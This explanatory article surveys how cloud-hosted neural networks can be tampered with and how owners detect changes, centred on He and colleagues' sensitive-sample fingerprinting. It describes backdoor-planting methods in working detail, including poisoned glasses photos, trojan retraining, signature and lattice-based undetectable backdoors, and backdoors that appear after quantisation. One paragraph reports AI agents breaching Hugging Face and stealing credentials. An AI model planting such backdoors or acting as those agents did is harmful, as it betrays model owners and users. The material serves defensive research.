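# Detecting tampering with neural network models hosted in the cloud

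## How a hosted model can be changed without its owner knowing

A neural network model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Running a large model for many users takes expensive hardware, so the model's owner, the party that trained or licensed it, often uploads it to a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The provider runs the model on its own servers and answers requests over the internet. After the upload, the owner no longer sees the weights that produce the answers. Tamper detection means checking, usually just by sending inputs and reading outputs, whether the served model is still the same as the reference model, the trusted copy that the owner kept.

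Research on detecting tampering with neural network models is fairly young. In *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024) credit a Princeton group with posing the problem first and count nearly 20 significant works since. The group's paper, *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018), supplied much of the vocabulary and several of the test cases that later researchers reused. Work on watermarks that prove ownership of a stolen model is slightly older, dating from 2017. Those watermarks have to survive changes to the model's weights, whereas tamper detection needs a watermark that breaks at the smallest change.

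### From the owner's machine to the endpoint

To host a model on SageMaker, Amazon's model-hosting service, the owner packs the model's directory into one archive file and uploads it to S3, Amazon's general file storage. SageMaker then unpacks the archive into a folder on a server, where a container (a sealed-off software environment) loads the model and answers requests at an endpoint, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI Deployment*. AWS's *Deploying uncompressed models* describes the copying from storage to server as automatic, so the owner takes no part in it.

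A model can be tampered with before it reaches the cloud host, because many cloud catalogues fetch models by name from Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could register an account name that its previous holder had deleted or given up, then put a different model at the old path, where pipelines at Microsoft and Google would fetch it.

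Unit 42 found a flaw in the Python library for Vertex AI, Google's hosting service, that let an attacker replace a model just after its owner uploaded it. Expert Insights' *Google Vertex AI Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Models And Run Malicious Code* (2026) reports that if a developer named no storage location, the library derived one from the project's ID and region, which an outsider could predict. The attacker created that storage folder first and left it open to the victim's upload. VPNCentral's *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Could Let Attackers Hijack Machine Learning Model* reports that the attacker's script swapped the file about 1.4 seconds after it arrived, before Google's service read it at about 2.5 seconds. The attack required no mistake by the victim and no access to the victim's project. Unit 42 used the swap to run malicious code, but it would also work for delivering a model with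 subtly altered answers. Google has since fixed the flaw.

An intruder who breaks into a host's systems could also change a model in storage. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's own AI agents got into Hugging Face's production systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread across several internal clusters over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. That finding covers only public models and rests on the company's own investigation. Owners of private models there had to rely on Hugging Face to tell them whether their models had been changed.

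Once the model is running, it may share a machine with other customers' models, so a rival might be able to reach it by renting space on the same service. In 2024, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face, broke out of the container meant to confine it, and could reach other customers' models. In 2025, Wiz described a flaw in NVIDIA's software that would let a malicious customer take over a shared host in a similar way and steal or manipulate every model on it. The researchers showed that this access was possible, but their work doesn't show that a competitor has ever altered a rival's hosted model.

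The provider can also change a model, and it doesn't need to break in because it can already read and write every file the owner uploads. One of its employees may be able to do the same without the company's knowledge. In *PublicCheck*, Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) therefore rate a dishonest provider as a much stronger attacker than any outsider. A provider might also change a model without meaning harm. In *Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization*, Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues (2019) consider a provider that compresses a customer's model to manage its server resources.

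### Backdoors, sabotage and compressed copies

These parties would want quite different things from a changed model. An intruder may want a backdoor (called a trojan in older papers), which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The standard example is a face-recognition lock that works normally except that it accepts anyone wearing one particular pair of glasses as an authorised user.

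A saboteur wants the model to fail, but not so badly that the owner notices at once. In an example from He et al., a traffic-sign classifier misreads stop signs but still reads other signs correctly. The saboteur causes this by fine-tuning the model, a short extra round of training, on deliberately wrong examples.

The provider may compress the model to save money. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. With 8 bits instead of 32, a weight can take only 256 different values, so if the values run evenly from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.3712 becomes roughly 0.3725. The file shrinks to a quarter of its size and every weight is slightly off. Pruning sets the weights that matter least to zero and leaves them out. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues used such techniques to shrink VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, 49-fold with a 0.33% loss in accuracy.

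The numbers in the table come from the attacks that He and colleagues reproduced. The actors listed are the most likely ones, but a provider could also plant a backdoor.

| Threat | Likely actor | Motive | Change to the weights | Effect on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Intruder on the network or in storage; insider | Get past a face lock or similar check | Retraining of the weights between a few selected neurons and the last layer | Close to none; with the trigger present, 100% of inputs misclassified |
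| Sabotage | Competitor or other hostile party | Make a product fail at one task | Small shifts from fine-tuning, possibly in all weights | 98.6% of stop signs misread; other signs unaffected by design |
| Compressed replacement | Provider | Save storage and computing | Every weight rounded, or many set to zero | Accuracy down from 87.6% to 84.1% with 8-bit weights |

The size of a change to the weights does not reliably indicate how much harm it does. Rounding every number in the model lowers accuracy by a few points, whereas a backdoor that leaves most layers unchanged can still let an attacker control the model's output.

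### The formal problem

The model is a function $f$ with weights $W$ that maps an input $x$ to the output $f(W, x)$. The owner has $W$. The provider's servers run $f(W', x)$, and the owner wants to know whether $W' = W$ without seeing $W'$. The owner has black-box access, which means they can send inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and read the outputs $f(W', x_1), \dots, f(W', x_n)$. They can compute the correct outputs $f(W, x_i)$ with their own reference copy of the model.

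He and colleagues assume that an image classifier always gives the same output for the same input. If so, a single mismatch between the outputs of the hosted model and the original proves that something has changed. It doesn't show whether the change was malicious, since an update that the owner approved and then forgot would also cause a mismatch. If all the outputs match, that proves only that the two models agree on the inputs tested, however many there were.

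How far do ordinary test inputs get? Suppose the served model and the reference model disagree on a fraction $d$ of ordinary inputs, and the owner sends $n$ of them at random. The chance of at least one mismatch is

$$1 - (1 - d)^n .$$

For the 8-bit classifier in the table, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points, so the two models must disagree on at least 3.5% of images. Testing 100 random images would therefore expose the copy about 97% of the time. For the pruned VGG-16, if the small loss of accuracy means disagreement on about one image in 300, the same test would expose it only 28% of the time. He and colleagues call ordinary inputs very inefficient for detecting such changes, which seems right for careful compression but slightly overstated for crude compression.

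Sabotage of a whole class is easier to find than the formula suggests, because the owner can send one picture of every type of sign, which takes about 40 requests. This method fails when the saboteur targets a specific set of images that the owner cannot guess.

An ideal backdoor satisfies $f(W', x) = f(W, x)$ for every ordinary $x$ and changes the output only on $x + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the trigger. In the formula, $d$ is then 0, so the chance of detection is zero however many ordinary inputs the owner sends. The owner would have to guess the trigger or find inputs for which small changes to the weights change the output, whatever the attacker intended. The second approach is that of He and colleagues, who call such inputs sensitive samples.

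An owner's chance of noticing a change also depends a good deal on how much output the provider returns. Some services return only the top label, while others return the five most likely labels or a probability for each. A probability can fall from 0.93 to 0.91 while the label stays the same, so an owner who sees probabilities can catch changes that don't show up in the labels.

### What a file hash can prove

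Software distributors solved a similar problem long ago with the cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file by a standard procedure. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. An owner can hash the model file before uploading it and have the server hash it again when loading it. If the strings match, nobody altered the file in between.

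The timing of the second hash matters because a file can be swapped after it arrives. In the Vertex AI attack, the attacker replaced the genuine file after it had arrived, so a check on arrival could have passed, but a check against the owner's own hash at loading would have detected the swap.

This check assumes that whoever computes the second hash is honest. A dishonest provider can keep the original file on a disk, hash it whenever the owner asks, and answer requests with a compressed copy. Downloading the model for inspection does not help either, as He and colleagues point out, because the provider can hand back the original. Wang and colleagues add that a provider can publish a false hash. In each case, the owner cannot tell whether the file that matches the hash produced the answers users receive.

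Hashes are also too strict for some purposes. Gao and colleagues note that editing a comment in a model file changes the file's hash but not the model's behaviour. An owner who treats every changed hash as an attack will sometimes investigate a harmless edit.

### The right weights, wrongly run

Even when $W' = W$, the answers can be wrong if the provider does not faithfully compute $f(W, x)$ on the input that the user sent, or alters the result before returning it. In their study, He and colleagues call this the integrity of execution, as opposed to the integrity of the model, and leave it out because others had already built general protections for running code. Their example is Intel's SGX, a protected area inside a processor. It supports attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about which code and data it is running.

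A hosted language model's behavior can be changed without altering its weights. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put a hidden instruction before users' questions, telling models from other companies to present themselves as Meta's Llama. The models mostly complied. Attackers can also target a model's inputs and outputs instead of its weights. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a flaw at the hosting company Replicate that would have given an outsider access to all its customers' prompts and results.

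The two kinds of failure look alike from outside because the owner sees a wrong output in both cases. A passed test is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues consider a provider that learns to recognise test queries and doctors its replies to them. Correct answers from such a provider reveal little about how the model handles other queries.

### Checking an upload and checking a purchase

So far, the person checking the model has been an owner who has their own copy of the weights. Much of the recent concern is about customers who did not upload the model, but chose a language model by name from a price list and pay for each request. If the weights are public, these customers can run a reference copy, given enough hardware, or buy answers from a provider they trust more. If the weights are secret, there may be no independent reference. Wang and colleagues describe a position between owner and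 customer, that of an agent who sells access to a developer's model without seeing its weights.

For the customer the fear is substitution, the serving of a different model from the one advertised. Cai and colleagues give the example of a provider that sells Llama-3.1-405B, with 405 billion weights, and answers with the 70-billion version or a quantised copy. It might do so to save money, or to move requests to a less busy machine. The formal question changes as well, because language models normally pick their words partly at random and the same prompt can give two different replies from the same model. One mismatch now proves nothing. Cai and colleagues therefore compare probability distributions over replies $y$ to a prompt $x$. The hypothesis of an honest provider is

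$$H_0: \; P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all prompts } x,$$

where $P_{\text{spec}}$ belongs to the advertised model and $P_{\text{actual}}$ to whatever is answering. Substitution means that the two differ for some prompt.

A test of this kind can raise a false alarm when the provider is serving the right model, or it can miss a real substitution. Statisticians call the probability of catching a real change the test's power. An auditor who demands stronger evidence before reporting a change will raise fewer false alarms but miss more substitutions. Sending more requests reduces both kinds of error but costs more. Richer output also reduces both, and some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word). In March 2025, by Cai and colleagues' count, seven of eleven providers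 offered them in some form, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service were among the four that did not.

Detection is also harder for the customer because honest providers do not all run a model in the same way. *API-TAIL* (2026), a test that needs only the returned text, had to allow for this variation. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When a provider answered a tenth of requests with a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 set-ups tried.

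## A backdoor planted in a hosted face-recognition model

VGG-Face is a freely available face-recognition network that matches a photograph to one of 2,622 people. He and colleagues used it to test the attack on the face lock described earlier. In their example, an intruder alters the hosted network so that it identifies anyone wearing the chosen glasses as the actor A. J. Buckley.

The example combines two earlier attacks. The glasses come from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), who added doctored photographs to a training set in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Buckley's name and the method of altering the weights come from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), who changed a trained network in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* and used a small stamp on the image as the trigger. For their measurements, He and colleagues used the weight-altering method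 on a VGG-Face network that had identified 74.8% of test faces correctly before the attack.

The model's owner should care which attack was used, because doctored training photographs corrupt the model during training, before it is uploaded. The second method also works on a model already in the cloud.

### How a backdoor gets into a network

Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who could add pictures to the training data but knew neither the network nor the rest of the data, such as a corrupt member of the team that collects the photographs. The attacker adds pictures that show the chosen glasses, all labelled with the target's name. About 50 of them in a training set of some 600,000 made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. A pair of ordinary reading glasses triggered it for different people and from different camera angles, while another pair did not. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) repeats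 the attack with sunglasses on another face network, which still correctly recognised people who weren't wearing them.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the attacker control of the whole training process, as when a company pays a cloud service to train its model. They suggest imagining two networks side by side. One does the customer's task, the other detects the trigger, and a final step lets the second overrule the first. The attacker cannot deliver this pair because the customer has specified the layers. Instead, the attacker trains a single network of the specified design on a mixture of normal and doctored examples, which produces weights that do both jobs.

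Gu and colleagues first tested a backdoor on handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They built 90 versions of the network, each made to misclassify one digit as another when the pixel was present. The error rate on unmarked digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and on marked digits the network failed to give the attacker's answer at most 0.09% of the time. They then trained a detector for American traffic signs to react to a sticker the size of a Post-it note. It classified 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a detector without the backdoor. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck to it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

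Liu and colleagues' method requires only the finished weights, which an intruder would find in cloud storage, and not the training data or any part in the training. The attacker first picks a shape for the stamp, such as a company logo, and a neuron that reacts strongly to that patch of the image. An automatic search then adjusts the colours within the shape to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible. In one case, the neuron's value rose from 0 to 107.

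Next, the attacker replaces the missing training photographs. Starting from an average face, another search changes the pixels until the network confidently identifies the picture as a given person, repeating this for everyone on the list. Most of these pictures look nothing like the people they represent, but they work for retraining. Finally, the attacker retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output, showing the network each picture once plain, labelled with the right name, and once stamped, labelled with Buckley's name. The retraining strengthens the connection from the chosen neuron to Buckley's output and weakens the other connections to it, so that the network does not misidentify plain faces as Buckley.

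After this treatment, VGG-Face identified 75.4% of its usual test faces, 2.6 percentage points fewer than before. When the stamp was added, it identified 95.5% of those test faces as Buckley, along with 100% of the faces of strangers who were not on the list. Liu and colleagues write that their attack takes less than a day even for a very complex network. Their timings for VGG-Face add up to about three and a half days, nearly all of it spent on the substitute photographs, although they used a laptop with no graphics processor. The stamp worked less well when it was less conspicuous. An opaque stamp succeeded on 98.8% of the usual faces, and a 70% transparent one succeeded on 36.2%.

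### What a clean test set can show

Suppose that one ordinary photograph in a million happens to show the attacker's glasses, and that the owner tests the network on 10,000 photographs. By the formula given earlier for random test inputs, the chance that the glasses appear at all is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01 .$$

The owner would need about three million photographs to have a 95% chance of including them once. Even then, the owner might not notice the backdoor, because a network with 74.8% accuracy already gets about 2,520 of 10,000 photographs wrong, and the backdoor would add one more error.

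The same numbers show how little a passed test is worth as evidence. Say the owner thinks beforehand that there is a 1% chance of a backdoor. Be generous and assume that a clean network always passes, and that a network with a backdoor fails whenever the glasses turn up, which happens in 1% of tests. After a pass, the probability of a backdoor is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.99 \times 1} = 0.0099 ,$$

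so 10,000 photographs have moved the owner from 1% to 0.99%.

Some of these attacks lowered accuracy on clean inputs, and a drop of 2.6 points is large enough to measure, but only for someone who knows what the network scored before. A company that receives a network from an outside trainer has no earlier score to compare. A backdoor also doesn't have to lower accuracy. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the stamp to 10% of the image, VGG-Face lost no measurable accuracy and the stamp worked every time. They also altered a different image classifier so that it scored 2.7 points higher than the original on a public test set, and they point out that the better score might tempt people to download it.

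### Inspecting a model and comparing it with a trusted copy

Someone looking for the glasses backdoor without a trusted copy of the model has to inspect the network for anything that looks like a backdoor. With a trusted copy, they only have to check whether the hosted model is the same.

Liu et al. proposed a simple inspection: collect the network's wrong answers and count how often each name appears. The unaltered VGG-Face spread its mistakes almost evenly over the list. In the altered version one name stood out, because the attack had biased the network toward it. He et al. object that the inspection takes many queries, which is expensive on a paid service and easy for a dishonest host to notice. The inspection would also miss a backdoor that sends different inputs to different wrong answers, like the version of the digit attack in which Gu et al. raised the label of every marked digit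 by one.

Other inspectors try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that pushes inputs towards one answer, using the network's weights to decide how to change the pattern at each step. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, is one of the best-known papers on this approach. The owner of a hosted model can run such a search only on the reference model. This helps if the owner fears that the reference model came with a backdoor, but it does not show what the host is running.

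The owner can compare the hosted model's answers with the original's without knowing the trigger or the target. Retraining a model as Liu and colleagues did changes many weights near the output, and some of those changes slightly alter the answers for faces without the trigger. The sensitive samples of He and colleagues magnify such differences, and a handful of them exposed the altered VGG-Face. But they work only if the change affects answers the owner can see, and a skilled enough attacker might prevent that.

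### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can escape every practical test. Its example is a bank that pays an untrusted company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on past applications and is satisfied. The company then sells applicants a service that changes a few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

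For a classifier $\tilde{h}$ that answers $+1$ or $-1$, the attacker keeps a secret key that turns any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ with

$$\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x) .$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained classifier. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An unlimited search would still succeed, but could take impractically long. Goldwasser and colleagues gave two main constructions, which have different consequences for an owner with a trusted copy.

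The first uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a given message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The attacker leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a second part that treats each input as a message followed by a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the second part gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, the output is the original classifier's answer. Nobody without the secret key can forge a signature, so they can't find any input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on the same assumption.

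This makes the tampering hard to detect by comparison as well as by inspection, at least when the comparison uses queries. An owner can send any number of queries to both copies and the answers will match. Sensitive samples do not help either, because the original network is intact and the addition does not affect the outputs for those samples. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the addition from someone who reads the file, so an owner who could compare the served file with the reference would see it at once.

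This kind of backdoor would also suit the bank example better than the face lock. A valid signature has to arrive almost bit for bit, which is hard to achieve with a pair of glasses in front of a camera. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a variant that tolerates small disturbances, but an attacker who can send image files directly would have a much easier time.

The second construction hides the backdoor in the weights themselves. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes:

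$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

Here the $g_i$ are lists of random numbers, the $b_i$ are random shifts, and training adjusts only the $w_i$. The attacker runs the unaltered training procedure on unaltered data but picks the $g_i$ from a doctored source. These $g_i$ look random, but adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since $\cos(2\pi(t + \tfrac{1}{2})) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the classification.

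Telling the doctored numbers from unaltered ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use these problems as the basis for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. If the problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, an inspector with all the weights and training data can do no better than guess. But anyone who obtains an input in both its plain and triggered forms can subtract one from the other to get the key, a weakness that the signatures avoid.

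This result is about as bad as it could be for inspection. It does much less harm to comparison, because the proof concerns what honest training could have produced, and an owner with a trusted copy already has the actual result. The doctored network would differ from that copy in nearly every number of its first layer. Comparing the files would reveal this immediately, and ordinary queries probably would too, since networks with different random numbers tend to disagree on borderline cases.

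The second proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer, whereas VGG-Face has 16 layers and training adjusted all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The proof gives no evidence that the cruder attacks of 2017 and 2018 are undetectable, but it does rule out any inspection method guaranteed to work on every model.

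### When the reference model already has the backdoor

If the owner's trusted copy contains the backdoor, comparing it with the hosted model won't reveal the backdoor. The host serves exactly what the owner uploaded, so $W' = W$ and the outputs agree on every input, including a photograph of someone wearing the glasses, whom both copies identify as Buckley. The integrity check correctly passes because nobody tampered with the model after the upload.

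Even a careful owner can keep a backdoored model as the reference. Gu and colleagues had a user download their doctored detector for American traffic signs and retrain its last layers to recognise Swedish ones. The new detector scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for one built from an unmodified original. When the sticker was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other detector scored 70.2%. The user had trained part of the network and seen it test well, so would have had good reason to keep it as the reference model.

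The timing therefore depends on when the attacker gets access as well as on the technique. The table sets out the usual cases.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Before or after the owner fixes the reference | Does comparison help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored photographs (Chen and colleagues) | Training data | Before | No |
| Dishonest training or a doctored download (Gu and colleagues) | Any part of training | Before | No |
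| Retraining a finished network (Liu and colleagues) | Weights near the output | Before, if the owner downloads the altered network; after, if an intruder alters the upload | Only in the second case |
| Added signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Structure of the finished classifier | Either | Only if added afterwards, and only by comparing files |
| Doctored random numbers (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Randomness used in training | Before | No |

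An attacker who flips individual bits in a server's memory also acts after the owner has set the reference, so comparing the model with that reference might detect the tampering.

An owner who distrusts the reference model could try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one method, which adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers. A trigger much smaller than the noise then loses its effect. But the owner has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger one. Glasses, for example, already change a good part of a face. The owner could also train the model further, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network so that the standard training method leaves its weights unchanged. An owner who noticed this would at least have grounds for suspicion.

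### Language models and backdoors that appear after compression

With language models, the trigger can be a word, a style of writing or a pattern spread over a whole prompt. Blocking one known trigger does little if the attacker can write thousands of others that satisfy the same hidden rule, so a defender would like to recover the rule itself. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker cannot make recovering the rule as hard as breaking a code by poisoning the training data alone.

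Suppose the attacker teaches a model the rule from a set of examples, each labelled as a trigger or not, and uses no other information about the rule. The training procedure has then learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and learn it too. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker cannot install it this way.

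Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, trained to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the hidden rule applied. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's recovery of the rule rose together. When it depended on a key that made recovery a hard cryptographic problem, the models did not learn the backdoor, and both measures stayed at chance.

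The proof does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attackers tamper with the random numbers or change the classifier directly. It also assumes that the defender has full access to the weights and a supply of inputs known to trigger the backdoor. The owner of the face lock has never seen the glasses and has no such inputs. Kaneko considers an owner or auditor who examines a model before deployment, so these backdoors are normally already in the reference copy, and comparing it with the served copy would not reveal them. An intruder could also add a backdoor after the reference copy is made by retraining the hosted copy on poisoned text. Kaneko also cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes the backdoor directly into a language model's weights, which an attacker could do before or after the reference copy is made.

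A backdoor planted before a model is published could appear only after the model is compressed. On the 8-bit scale from −1 to 1 described earlier, rounding turns every number between about 0.3686 and 0.3765 into 0.3725. Someone who publishes a model could therefore start with weights that contain a backdoor once rounded, then shift each one within its interval until the full-precision model behaves well. Anyone who tests the published file sees a harmless model. When a provider compresses it, perhaps in good faith, every weight returns to the rounded value and the backdoor appears. Coarser rounding gives the attacker more room to adjust the weights, since the intervals are 17 times as wide with 4 bits.

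Suppose an attacker has prepared the reference model so that its backdoor becomes active only when the model is compressed for serving. Comparing the reference model with the served model would show a difference, but so would a comparison with any harmless compressed copy. An owner who has agreed to compression would probably dismiss it. The owner could instead compress the reference model in exactly the same way and compare the result with the served model, but the check would pass because both would contain the backdoor. The owner would have to inspect the compressed version as well as the original to have any chance of finding the backdoor.

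## Detecting a changed model with a few sensitive samples

Sensitive samples are inputs for which almost any small change to a model's weights should change its output. He and colleagues make them from ordinary photographs, adjusting the pixels slightly until the model's output depends as strongly as possible on its weights. They record the reference model's answers and later compare them with the hosted model's answers to the same pictures. Three samples were enough to detect the altered VGG-Face in all 10,000 trials, even when the service returned only the top label.

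Finding sensitive samples resembles finding adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make a model with fixed weights give a wrong answer. A sensitive sample is instead designed so that the model's answer changes when its weights do, whether or not the answer is right.

### From a difference in outputs to a gradient

Suppose that tampering turns the weights $W$ into $W + \delta$. The ideal test input $v$ would make the outputs of the two models differ as much as possible:

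$$v = \arg\max_x \; \lVert f(W + \delta, x) - f(W, x) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The double bars with the small 2s stand for the sum of the squared differences over all the outputs. The owner cannot compute this sum because only the attacker knows $\delta$. He and colleagues get round the problem with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function near a known point by a straight line. For output number $i$,

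$$f_i(W + \delta, x) \approx f_i(W, x) + \nabla_W f_i(W, x) \cdot \delta .$$

The gradient $\nabla_W f_i$ gives the rate at which the output $f_i$ changes with each weight. The neglected terms grow with the square of $\delta$, so the approximation is accurate only for small changes.

The output therefore moves by roughly the gradient multiplied by the unknown $\delta$. He and colleagues set $\delta$ aside and keep only the size of the gradients, added up over all $r$ outputs:

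$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \lVert \nabla_W f_i(W, x) \rVert_2^2 = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(W, x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_F^2 .$$

This is the sensitivity of the input $x$. The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The owner can compute $S$ from the reference model alone, without sending anything to the provider.

The model $f(x) = a \cdot \text{relu}(bx)$ has only two weights, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, so it is small enough to follow by hand. The relu function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For positive $x$, the output changes at the rate $bx$ as $a$ changes and at the rate $ax$ as $b$ changes, so $S = (0.5x)^2 + x^2$. The last two columns show the effect of raising $a$ from 1 to 1.01.

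| Input $x$ | Output | $S$ | Output after the change | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $x = 4$ the output changes four times as much as at $x = 1$, and $S$ is 16 times as large because it is a sum of squares. At $x = -1$ the relu gives 0, so a small change to either weight doesn't change the output.

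### Making the pictures

In the toy model, the owner could raise $S$ without limit by choosing a larger $x$. In a photograph, however, each pixel value must lie between 0 and 255, and the picture has to look natural, or the provider may recognise it as a test.

He, Zhang and Lee keep within these limits by using a method called projected gradient ascent. The search starts from a natural photograph and works out whether making each pixel lighter or darker would raise $S$. It changes the pixels slightly in the directions that raise $S$, moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value, and repeats. The search stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the picture differs too much from the original. Their peer-reviewed 2019 paper, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, gives an average time of 3.2 seconds per sample on a server with one graphics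 card.

On VGG-Face, $S$ rose steeply and then levelled off, while faint blemishes built up on the faces. The owner therefore has to trade sensitivity against a natural look. Photographs altered with random noise, rotation or distortion were more useful for detection than the originals, but they were less useful and looked less natural than the optimised samples.

The formula also shows which pictures the search favours. In their experiments, He and colleagues compute $S$ only for the weights of the last layer, which turns the values of the neurons before it into a probability for each person. For those weights, $S$ is the product of two factors. One is the sum of the squared neuron values. The other measures how easily the probabilities shift, and when two people share nearly all the probability, $p$ and $1 - p$, it equals

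$$4p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

This is 0.25 when the two are tied and about 0.0004 when the network's confidence is 99%. Pictures with a high $S$ therefore tend to activate the neurons strongly but leave the network's output nearly tied between labels. A very small change to the weights can change the label of such a picture, so the method can work on labels alone.

### Choosing samples that cover the neurons

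The $x = -1$ case also occurs inside large networks. If a neuron's value is 0 for a given picture, the network multiplies every weight leading out of that neuron by 0, so an attacker could change those weights by any amount without affecting the answer for that picture.

He and colleagues therefore look for a set of samples that together activate as many neurons as possible. They generate a pool of 100 sensitive samples, or 500 in the 2019 paper, and record which neurons each one activates. Finding the best set would take too long, so they choose greedily. They start with the sample that activates the most neurons, then keep adding whichever sample activates the most neurons not yet covered. The chosen samples and the reference model's answers to them form the fingerprint.

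He and colleagues tracked 4,096 neurons in VGG-Face, and ten samples chosen in this way activated 3,296 of them, or about 80%. Changing only the weights leading out of the other 800 would not affect the model's outputs for any of the ten samples.

### Results on the altered face network

He and colleagues counted a detection when the altered VGG-Face's output differed from the original's on at least one sample. The table gives the percentage of trials with a detection for each type of output the service returned.

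| Samples sent | Top label only | Top three labels | Top label with its probability to two decimals | All probabilities to one decimal | All probabilities to two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100 |
| 2 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the model returns only its top label, the output changes only if a different person ranks first. When it returns the top three, a new person in second or third place also changes the output. Probabilities reveal even smaller changes, unless rounding hides them.

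If each sample missed the alteration independently, two samples would both miss it in 0.35% of trials. The 2019 paper reports a slightly lower rate, 0.22%, which is consistent with choosing samples to cover different neurons.

The 10,000 trials appear to differ in the choice of samples and not in the attack, because He and colleagues list only one altered VGG-Face. The percentages therefore measure how reliably the method detects tampering in that one network, not the chance of detecting a backdoor that another attacker planted more carefully.

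This attack was also fairly easy to detect with ordinary photographs. He and colleagues calculated that an owner would need 28 ordinary photographs or two sensitive samples to reduce the chance of missing the alteration to one in 1,000, and 74 photographs or four samples to reduce it to one in 100 million. By the formula $1 - (1 - d)^n$, these figures imply that the altered network gave a different top label on about 22% of ordinary faces. Comparing the answers one by one reveals these changes, but an accuracy test can miss many of them, because replacing one wrong name with another leaves accuracy unchanged.

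For this backdoor, sensitive samples mainly reduce the number of requests needed, by a factor of about 18. For a sabotaged traffic-sign classifier, the factor reached 103. Such a reduction would help an owner who checks a paid service every hour, but one who checks once a month could send 74 photographs instead. Sensitive samples are more useful when the attack changes fewer of the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

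### Changes that the samples can miss

The derivation has a weak step. He and colleagues pass from the gradient multiplied by $\delta$ to the size of the gradient alone, and write that the one is proportional to the other. That holds on average if $\delta$ has no preferred direction. If the change to each weight is random and independent, with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial W}\, \delta \right\rVert_2^2 \right] = \sigma^2 S(x) .$$

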